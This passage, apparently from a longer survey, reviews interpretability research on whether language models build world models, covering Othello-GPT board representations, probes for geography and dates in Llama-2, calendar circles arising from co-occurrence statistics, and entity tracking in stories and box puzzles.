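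Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for such rules throughout the network. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, which predicted the neuron's activation from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth layer, the trees predicted activation well (*R*² above 0.7) for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

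They then switched off the neurons for one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 a legal move. For squares away from the centre, when that pattern made the move legal, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made it legal. The neurons therefore contribute to predicting the moves their trees describe, but in most cases other parts of the network kept the probability above that threshold.

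Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder rule may be enough. Yet the model still used its board representation in these later positions. When they edited that representation, the predictions changed as expected, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 for the unedited model.

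Mitchell accepts that the board representation affects Othello-GPT's moves, but doubts that it amounts to a coherent model. If the students are right, Othello-GPT is like Ptolemy's epicycles, mostly accurate but neither compact nor adaptable, and it could not easily switch to a 10 × 10 board.

One reply is that the model still represents the board and uses the local rules to compute it. Later layers use the result, which is why changing one square in the representation correctly changes which moves the model predicts are legal. The model also represents some of what changes between positions. Nanda and colleagues found a direction in its activations for whether the latest move had flipped a disc, and subtracting that direction changed the predicted moves roughly as expected.

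A collection of local checks can also implement a proper algorithm. For example, some electronic circuits add long numbers using many small checks instead of carrying one digit at a time. For Othello-GPT, the question is whether a short description, such as one rule repeated for every square, can generate all its rules. The students' example is some evidence against this, since that neuron's rule does not carry over to other parts of the board. But Singh and colleagues could describe only about half the neurons in the sixth layer with such rules, and they cite work on circuits that track changes of ownership over several moves without them.

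*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the probability the model gives to illegal moves, which rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The 0.01% error rate can be much lower because it counts only the top prediction. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify whether an illegal move used an occupied square, trapped nothing or belonged to the other player. The paper did not test whether the model uses this information.

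### Other models and other rules

Othello-GPT is one small network, so Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After more than 20 million random games, every model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. After only 20,000 games, models that started from random weights had error rates of 24–38%. Pretraining on ordinary text often increased the error rate. After 20,000 games, Llama-2's error rate was 41.5% with pretraining and 35.4% without it.

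Yuan and Søgaard consider their evidence stronger than that from earlier probes because they could align the activations of different models with a linear map. For random games, the aligned activations had cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.93, where 1 means identical directions. However, this compares the models with one another, not with the true board. The aligned models were trained on only 20,000 games and made many illegal moves, so they may have learned the same faulty shortcuts.

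In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested whether a model's representation of the board depends on one set of rules. They trained each model on two games at once. In one variant, only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line change colour, so the same moves can lead to a different board than in standard Othello. Editing the model's representation of the variant's board worked almost as well with probe directions from standard Othello as with the variant's own.

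In another pair, the second game was standard Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of only 0.03, but a rotation at each layer raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The models evidently reuse one format for the board, which would be surprising if they had learned a separate collection of rules for each game.

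The format is shared, but the model still has to apply the right rules. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice of rules to a few components in the fourth and fifth layers. They took openings that were legal in both standard Othello and the first variant, and measured the probability the model gave to next moves that were legal in only one of the games. Normally, 48% of that probability went to the moves legal only in standard Othello. Steering the components could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%.

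The models did not always represent both boards. In a third variant, players remove trapped discs from the board, and after about 12 moves a random game of the variant is almost never also legal in standard Othello. When Chawla and colleagues gave the model longer sequences that were legal in both games, a probe recovered the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. Such sequences were so rare in training that representing a second board would hardly have improved the model's predictions.

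### From closed games to ordinary text

*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) treats Othello-GPT as the cleanest demonstration that language models contain world models. The games show that a network trained only to predict the next token can form a representation of a hidden state and use it, without explicit information that the state exists. This refutes the argument that next-token prediction can only produce surface statistics.

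But Othello makes this outcome more likely than ordinary text does. The moves determine the board completely, while a story leaves most of its world undescribed. When the moves are random, a model can only predict which ones are legal. That depends on the board, so representing the board more accurately directly improves the predictions. In text, a model can often predict the next word from grammar or the few words before it. Othello-GPT also had 25 million parameters for a board of 64 squares and was trained on 20 million games with the same rules.

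The results are weaker when these conditions are less fully met. Models trained on fewer games made many more illegal moves, and the second board in *MetaOthello* degraded where it was rarely useful. A large language model is trained on far more text than this, but perhaps on only a few passages about any particular kind of situation. The chess models show that random play is not essential if there are enough human games, but Karvonen cautions that chess has well-defined rules and lacks the ambiguity of natural language.

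Text also makes it harder to know what to probe for. An Othello disc has only two plausible sets of labels, and the first team still chose the one that a linear probe could not read. A story about a widow selling her house has no agreed list of things to label. If a linear probe fails to find the owner of the house, the model may have failed to track the sale, or it may represent ownership in terms that nobody has tested.

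## Do models trained on ordinary text represent places and dates, or only word associations?

Places and dates largely avoid this labelling problem because researchers can check a probe against agreed answers, such as a city's latitude in an atlas or the year of a historical figure's death in a biographical dictionary. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) did this on a large scale in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave the models names with no story around them, so their study concerns what a model learned about the world in training rather than how it follows a particular text.

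### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark collected six sets of names with known locations or dates. They fitted linear probes at every layer of the three Llama-2 models. The table gives *R*² on held-out names at a layer 60% of the way through each model.

| Names and property | Number | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide, coordinates | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
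| Places in the United States, coordinates | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City, coordinates | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Probe scores rose over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better on every dataset. The Pythia models, which were trained on 300 billion tokens compared with Llama-2's 2 trillion, did clearly worse. The New York City dataset was the hardest, probably because most of the city's schools, churches and bridges are obscure. Adding a hidden layer to the probes improved the scores only slightly, and sometimes lowered them. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made little difference,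 but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model". They do not claim to have found a model of how the world changes.

They also raise an objection to their own map, a version of the shortcut described earlier for French names. Llama-2 might have only a separate direction for each country, and the probe could assign each direction a typical latitude. The geography would then be in the probe's weights, learned from the atlas, and not in Llama-2.

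To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with one country left out of the training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. For Llama-2-70B, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. They call this weak evidence for a real map, because the the probe could get the same result from activation directions that represent larger regions, such as southern Europe.

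The researchers then looked for signs that the models use this information. Some individual neurons have weights that point in nearly the same direction as the probe, and their activity follows location or date. The activity of one neuron in Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When the researchers held that activity at different values while the model completed a sentence such as "*It* by Stephen King was written in 19", the predicted decade changed.

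Switching neurons off gave more mixed results. Switching off one space neuron made Llama-2-7B worse at predicting climate classifications and temperatures, and switching off another made it worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". When the time neurons were switched off, the largest losses were mostly on song and album titles, not dates. These neurons affect predictions about related topics, but that is not yet evidence that the model uses a map. A more direct test would change a city's encoded position, as in the earlier example of Paris. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test, but for relations between objects, such as "above" and "left of", rather than between places on Earth. Steering produced the intended relation in 74.3% of cases.

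### How much static word vectors recover

Barenholtz repeated the probing on two of the six datasets, places worldwide and historical figures, but replaced Llama-2's activations with static word embeddings, averaged over the words in each name. *R*² was 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death, depending on the embeddings. Probes on Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 and 0.78, close to the original results.

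This is possible because of the words that appear around a name. Vectors for places further east tend to be closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while those for places further west tend to be closer to "Purdue" and "UCLA". None of these words specifies a longitude, but some correlate with a coordinate at up to 0.45.

Most of Llama-2's advantage over the static embeddings arises in the layers after its input vectors, since the input vectors alone scored about as well as the static embeddings. Averaged over all the tokens of a name, they scored 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death. The advantage does not come from having more numbers per name, because compressing Llama-2's activations to 300 numbers barely lowered the scores.

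Those layers can identify which place or person a name refers to. An average of word vectors cannot distinguish two places called Georgia. Barenholtz therefore added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and from the articles it links to. Georgia the country and Georgia the state have separate vectors, which still involve no processing of context. The next table covers only names that have such a vector. These names are somewhat easier for every method. The coordinate columns list latitude first, then longitude.

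| Representation | *R*², coordinates | Median error | Correlation within countries | *R*², year of death | Median error | Correlation within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 years | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.65 | 150 years | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 years | 0.14 |
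| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 years | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 years | 0.12 |

The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B on year of death, as measured by *R*². Once someone has identified the right place or person, fixed associations are enough to recover most of the information that the probes found.

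### Sorting into countries and ordering within them

Coarse information is enough for a high *R*². Barenholtz calculated the score for a method that is given each place's true country and predicts the average position of that country's training places. It scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2. The equivalent method for dates, which is given the true century, scores almost exactly 1 on year of death because the dates span nearly 3,000 years.

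To measure what remains, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated the results. A method that predicts from the country alone scores zero on this test. As the table shows, Llama-2 does better than the static vectors, but even its correlations are low. Replacing each of Llama-2's latitude predictions with the average prediction for that country raises *R*² from 0.88 to 0.93. No representation usefully orders historical figures within a century.

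This comparison may understate how much local geography Llama-2's activations contain. Ridge regression minimises the total error, and almost all the variation in the data lies between countries, so ordering towns within France correctly barely reduces that error. Barenholtz also removed from the activations what country membership could linearly predict, and fitted new probes to the rest. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what averaged word vectors could predict lowered them to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions of the same total variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52. So most of this local order does not come from the associations of the words in a name, at least linearly. The article vectors order places better than averaged word vectors do, so they might account for more of it.

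### When a whole continent is missing

Holding out a country leaves its neighbours in the probe's training data. When Barenholtz held out one continent at a time, every representation did worse than guessing the average position. *R*² for Llama-2 was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with −0.03 and −0.68 for the article vectors. When the Americas were held out, the Llama-2 probe misplaced half of the American places by more than 152° of longitude, roughly the difference between Chicago and Karachi.

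This is only weak evidence against a map, because a probe trained without places in the Americas has to extrapolate to locate them. Longitude also jumps from 180° to −180° in the Pacific, and a linear formula cannot reproduce that jump.

Time gives a fairer test, because a missing period can have known periods on both sides. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and held out each in turn. Llama-2 scored 0.19 overall and Pythia 0.11, while the static vectors all scored below zero. For deaths between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years for Llama-2 and 183 for GloVe. Llama-2 clearly did better here, but its dates were still rough. Someone who knew only the period could guess 1707 for every figure and have a median error of about 54 years.

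In these tests, Llama-2 improves on averaged static word vectors mainly by choosing the right country or century. Its improvement on the article vectors, which already identify the place, is mostly in precision. Its median error is less than a third of theirs, and it orders places within countries somewhat better. *R*² can hide a difference in precision. Pythia has about the same *R*² on coordinates as the article vectors but half their median error, probably because it places most names fairly well and a few very badly, and *R*² penalises large errors heavily.

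The article vectors show that associations can be sufficient, but not that Llama-2 uses nothing else, and Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models. The vectors have an unfair advantage because Llama-2 must infer which entity a name refers to, and because they come from Wikipedia, the source of many test items. The largest model in the comparison had 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better on missing continents. The control also does not bear on causal findings, including Gurnee and Tegmark's neuron experiments and the edits to Othello boards, because static vectors have no later computation to intervene on. Barenholtz proposes testing items whose described location conflicts with the one their name suggests.

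### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. They grouped similar directions and examined each group, which revealed the weekday circles mentioned earlier and, in both models, circles that held the months in calendar order. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

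To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, so although it has the circles, it cannot use them for this task. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers replaced the point for one day with the point for another and set the remaining activations to their average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the entire layer's activations. The position on the circle therefore helps determine which day or month the model starts from.

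*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B gets the answer by ordinary addition rather than by rotating that point around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of its activations from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100. Sums of 9 and 21 stayed distinct, although both mean September. In the other direction, copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February".

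Feucht and colleagues found the circle in the activations for the month's name, but not at the point where the model combines the two inputs. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, because they changed the input month. The finding means that the shape of a representation is a poor guide to the algorithm that uses it.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) conclude in *Spokes, not a Ring* that Llama-3.1-8B represents weekdays as seven separate states arranged in a circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues confirmed these shifts but found them to be at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway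 to the next day changed the train departure time the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle moved it by one to two hours. They caution that continuous properties, such as colour, may behave differently.

### Why co-occurrence produces a circle

Calendar circles also appear in static word embeddings. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and let *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ be the probabilities of the individual words. Define

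*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

This is zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if more often. Programs such as Word2Vec choose word vectors whose dot products approximately match *M*.

Suppose that *M*ᵢⱼ depends only on the interval between two words in a cycle. The following example uses the four seasons and invented values.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
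|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The coordinates of the word vectors come from the matrix's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that the matrix only rescales when it multiplies them. For example, multiplying the matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for spring, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for summer, and −0.8 and 0 for the other two seasons. This is 0.8 times the original list, so its eigenvalue is 0.8. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue, because moving every season forward by one leaves the matrix unchanged. The other two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 2.2, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2.

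The coordinates come from scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The list of ones gives every season the same coordinate, so it does not affect their arrangement. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.8 place spring at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63). These points are evenly spaced around a circle, in calendar order. The last eigenvector adds a smaller coordinate of 0.22 or −0.22.

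The circle dominates because neighbouring seasons occur together more often than opposite ones. If *c*₁ is the value for neighbours and *c*₂ the value for opposites, the eigenvalue is 1 − *c*₂ for the circle and 1 − 2*c*₁ + *c*₂ for the alternating pattern. The first is larger exactly when *c*₁ > *c*₂.

The same argument works for *n* words. Write *c*(*d*) for the value at interval *d*, and multiply row *i* of the matrix by the list of values cos(2π*j*/*n*):

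Σ_d *c*(*d*) cos(2π(*i* + *d*)/*n*) = cos(2π*i*/*n*) × Σ_d *c*(*d*) cos(2π*d*/*n*)

The interval is the same in both directions, so *c*(*d*) = *c*(−*d*) and the sine terms cancel. The cosine list is therefore an eigenvector, and so is the matching sine list, with the same eigenvalue. Together they place word *i* on a circle at an angle of 2π*i*/*n*. Faster waves are also eigenvectors. For the months, they usually have smaller eigenvalues, and they bend the circle into a saddle shape.

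### The season behind the words

The symmetry holds only approximately in real text, and the circle does not even depend on months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues describe a test that removes all sentences in which two months co-occur. In practice they edited the matrix for English Wikipedia, setting the value for every pair of months to zero, as if months met only by chance. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for its 25,000 most common words. The months still formed a circle in the correct order. (They left out "May" when locating the circle, because the word has another meaning.)

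The order of the months survives the edit because the time of year acts as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that influences how often many words besides the months occur. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December", and "beach" near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Adding more seasonal words increases the eigenvalues for the circle, while the edit always affects the same 144 entries.

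The theory extends to properties that do not repeat. Historical years form an open curve. In Wikipedia, this curve has kinks around the two world wars because so many articles discuss them. For the 48 contiguous American states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that how often two states are mentioned together depends only on the distance between them. The resulting patterns resembled those in static embeddings and in Google's language model Gemma 2 2B.

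It also explains why linear probes can read coordinates from such curved shapes. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so a probe can combine a few waves to estimate the year or the latitude. The proof assumes that the words are evenly spaced, but cities are spaced unevenly.

Text about skiing and beaches has seasonal patterns because the world has seasons, so a model that learns these word associations also learns part of the world's structure. We would therefore expect to find a circle or a rough map inside a language model whether it represents places and dates or only word associations. It is also disputed whether structure learned this way amounts to a world model.

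### From the calendar to chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) generalises the proof to other symmetries. If a set of transformations leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, those transformations determine the possible shapes of the embeddings, and the text determines how prominent each shape is. For the months, the transformations are shifts along the calendar.

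The second example is music. Moving two chords up by the same amount, or turning both upside down, should leave how often they occur together roughly unchanged. In 371 Bach chorales, this symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation in the co-occurrence matrix of the 24 major and minor chords. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the actual embeddings.

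Their third example is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches their positions in the sky. Storan and colleagues show that a sphere should appear if co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, along with finer patterns, the spherical equivalent of higher-frequency waves. These patterns appeared in the expected order in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), the average cosine similarity between the decoded and true positions was 0.92.

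They also built static embeddings from four old stargazing guides totaling only 131,000 tokens. The similarity was 0.55, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled the positions. Simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would match the language model, so the model's sharper sphere may require only more data. But the kind of text matters. They chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books because the guides' statistics followed positions in the sky, and a general sample of Wikipedia 130 times larger showed no such pattern.

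The theorems cover only word embeddings, and the resemblance to language models is an empirical finding. A word embedding gives "May" a single vector, which has to average the month with the verb. A language model can use context to separate the two, which the theory leaves out. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the word "May" alone, its activations stayed away from the circle of months at every layer. When they wrote "The month of the year is May", the activations for "May" moved towards their place between April and June over successive layers.

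## Do models keep track of the situation a text describes?

The latitude of Paris is the same in every text, so a model can learn it in training and keep it in its weights. But the contents of a box in a story are specific to that story, and the next sentence may change them. Researchers call the task of following such changes entity tracking.

| Sentence | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
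| The ring is in Box 1, the lemon is in Box 2, and Box 3 is empty. | ring | lemon | empty |
| Put the whistle in Box 2. | ring | lemon, whistle | empty |
| Move the ring from Box 1 to Box 3. | empty | lemon, whistle | ring |
| Remove the lemon from Box 2. | empty | whistle | ring |

Box 1 ends up empty and only the whistle is left in Box 2, but neither fact is stated in the text. To complete "Box 2 contains the", a model has to combine three of the four sentences. Sentence order can matter too. "Remove the ring from Box 1. Put the ring in Box 1" leaves the ring in the box, while the reverse order leaves the box empty. Averaged static embeddings are identical for both versions, so the baseline that did well on places and dates cannot solve this task.

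### Beakers and treasure chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such states in BART and T5. Both models have an encoder, which reads the whole input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The researchers trained both models further on two kinds of text, with the sole task of predicting how each text continues. Each Alchemy text lists the coloured liquid in several beakers, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The TextWorld texts come from an adventure game with rooms, chests and keys.

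The probe for a beaker used the activations at the words that first described the beaker to predict its contents after the last instruction. This is possible because an encoder's activations at early words can depend on later ones, unlike those of a GPT model. The table shows how often the probe's predictions were all correct for one entity, such as a beaker or a chest, and for the whole situation.

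| Method | Alchemy, one entity | Alchemy, whole situation | TextWorld, one entity | TextWorld, whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on T5 without the further training | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guessing the most frequent final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

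The scores for single entities are less impressive than they look. In Alchemy, 62.7% of beakers ended with the contents they started with, and a probe can get those right by reading the opening list. Kim and Schuster (2023) raised this objection, and *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) attributes most of the reported accuracy to such trivial cases. But even if the probe was right about all of those beakers, it must also have been right about at least a third of the others (12.8 of the remaining 37.3 percentage points).

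Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether the models use this information. They wrote pairs of texts with the same opening list. The first text ended by draining one beaker, and the second by draining another. In the first text's activations, they replaced those at the second beaker's description with the ones from the second text. The combination, which no real text had produced, should represent a situation in which both beakers are empty. The decoder should then avoid instructions that use either beaker. With T5, 75.4% of instructions met this condition, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. With BART, the edit raised the share to 57.7%, from 20.4% and 16.1%.

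The decoder therefore uses the encoded contents, though imperfectly. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested models by their predictions instead of with probes, and its results contradict those of Li, Nye and Andreas.

### From boxes to stories

Kim and Schuster built a stricter test using boxes like those above. Each text describes seven boxes and then up to 12 operations on them. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) uses the same test but separates out the boxes that no operation affects, since a model can answer correctly about those by copying the opening description.

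Early results suggested that tracking requires a large model trained on a lot of computer code. Drożdż and Heilbron recount that text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters failed, and GPT-3.5 was the first to succeed. Among open models, one with 13 billion parameters succeeded after training on an extra 500 billion tokens of code. Code may help because variables in a program change from line to line, or simply because the boxes test reads somewhat like a program.

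Drożdż and Heilbron therefore wrote short stories in which characters pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. They gave the stories to language models and to 48 people. People typed an object's final location correctly 87.2% of the time when the story had one object that stayed in place, but only 65.0% of the time when it had three objects that moved among three locations. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference to their accuracy.

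For the smaller models, the researchers checked whether the model gave the correct location a higher probability than a wrong one. The Pythia models' accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right, even in the most complex stories. Accuracy held up when the objects had invented names or were improbable in the setting, so the models were not just relying on where such objects usually are.

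The comparison favours the models in one respect, because people had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer, while a model can attend to every word of the story as it answers. A model can also correctly answer the question about an object's location by finding the last sentence that moves the object, without updating a picture of the scene.

### How a model connects an object to its box

Before a model can track changes, it has to represent which object is in which box. This is called binding. Representing only "ring", "lemon", "Box 1" and "Box 2" would not be enough to identify the box that holds the lemon. Earlier studies found that language models often bind objects to boxes by position. The first object and the first box share one marker, the second pair shares another, and the model uses a box's marker to find its object.

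*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) used binding to read whole statements from a model's activations. Its propositional probes identify people and properties at individual words, then pair each person with the properties whose activations match along the directions that carry binding. From a text saying that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, the probes recover who has which job. In some cases the recovered statements matched the text when the model's answer did not, for example when the prompt contained an instruction meant to mislead the model.

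Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, traced binding in CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 model, by copying the outputs of individual attention heads between runs. Suppose the text begins "The ring is in Box 1, the lemon is in Box 2" and ends "Box 2 contains the". The model finds the lemon in four steps:

1. In the early layers, attention heads at the first "2" read the phrase around it and record the lemon's position, second in the list.
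2. In the middle layers, heads at the "2" in the question look back to the first "2" and copy that position.
3. Other heads in the middle layers copy the position from the question's "2" to the last word, "the".
4. In the later layers, heads at "the" attend to the second object in the list and raise the probability of "lemon".

The third step passes on the object's position rather than the word "lemon". Tang and colleagues confirmed this by copying in the activations at "the" from another text, which had different objects in a different order. The model then named the object at the corresponding position in the text it was reading. It handles "Put the whistle in Box 2" the same way, using some different heads but the same directions to represent the position.

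These steps retrieve an object but do not update anything. To test whether the model keeps a running record of what is in each box, Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the final "the". Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about were almost 90% accurate, where chance is about 50%. Probes that predicted which box an object was in, regardless of the box being asked about, were less than 30% accurate, where chance is about 12%. The researchers also could not decode updated contents from the sentences about individual operations. Linear probes could have missed a nonlinear record, but the results suggest that the model gathers the relevant sentences only when it reaches the question.

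The model handles removal by a cruder rule. "Remove the lemon from Box 2" leaves a tag on the word "lemon" that makes the model less likely to name the lemon later, whichever box the question is about. When Tang and colleagues erased this tag at the object's name, the model named the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number had no such effect.

In the original test each object is in only one box, so this rule gives correct answers. Tang and colleagues predicted that the rule would fail in three other situations. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

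| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that does not contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The first situation might confuse a person too, since the instruction looks like a mistake, but the second would not. In the second, the removal tag clearly caused most of the failures, because erasing it restored the object in about three quarters of them. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed when an object returned, so larger models do not share every weakness of smaller ones. The study does not cover models released after 2024.

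The state of a box can be decoded from these models mainly after they read a question about that box. This is weaker tracking than in Othello-GPT, which represents the board after every move. The difference may be because predicting ordinary text rarely requires keeping track of every box.

### A grid learned from a list of words

In 2025, Park and colleagues tested whether a model can learn an entirely new structure from its prompt. They assigned unrelated words to the points of a graph, such as a 4 × 4 grid, and gave models a random walk, which is a list where each word is a neighbour of the one before. If the neighbours of "lamp" are "river" and "coin", only those two words can follow "lamp". As the walk grew longer, the arrangement of the models' activations for the words came to resemble the grid.

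Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, replicated this in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. One of their measures is the normalised Dirichlet energy. Let *h*ᵢ be the average activations for word *i*, and let *A*ᵢⱼ be 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The measure is

Σᵢⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / Σᵢⱼ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

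The measure is low when neighbours have similar activations. Suppose "lamp", "river" and "coin" lie on a line in that order, with single activations of 0, 1 and 2. The squared distances between neighbours add up to 1 + 1 = 2, and those between all pairs add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so the measure is 2/6, or 0.33. Swapping the activations of "river" and "coin" raises it to (4 + 1)/6, or 0.83.

A low value does not establish that the model has inferred a map, because neighbours on the grid also appear side by side in the prompt, and co-occurrence alone can produce such shapes, as it does for the months. It matters more whether the model can use the arrangement for something other than continuing the walk.

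Lepori and colleagues found that models reliably chose a valid next word when the walk was part of their own reply. The models often failed when the walk was in the user's message, separated from the answer by a few formatting tokens, although their activations mirrored the graph equally well in both cases.

In a second task, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as pairs of words in which the second was two steps below the first, and the model had to apply the rule to another word. The open models reached about 40% on the 4 × 4 grid and generally did poorly elsewhere. For one-step rules, even choosing a random neighbour from the walk would score 33% on that grid. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

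Lepori and colleagues then tested four reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5), which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models did much better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so their difficulty was in working out the grid or using it. Cutting the written reasoning short often made Gemini 2.5 Pro perform worse, but switching it off sometimes helped Gemini 2.5 Flash.

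### Demonstrations that elicit the map

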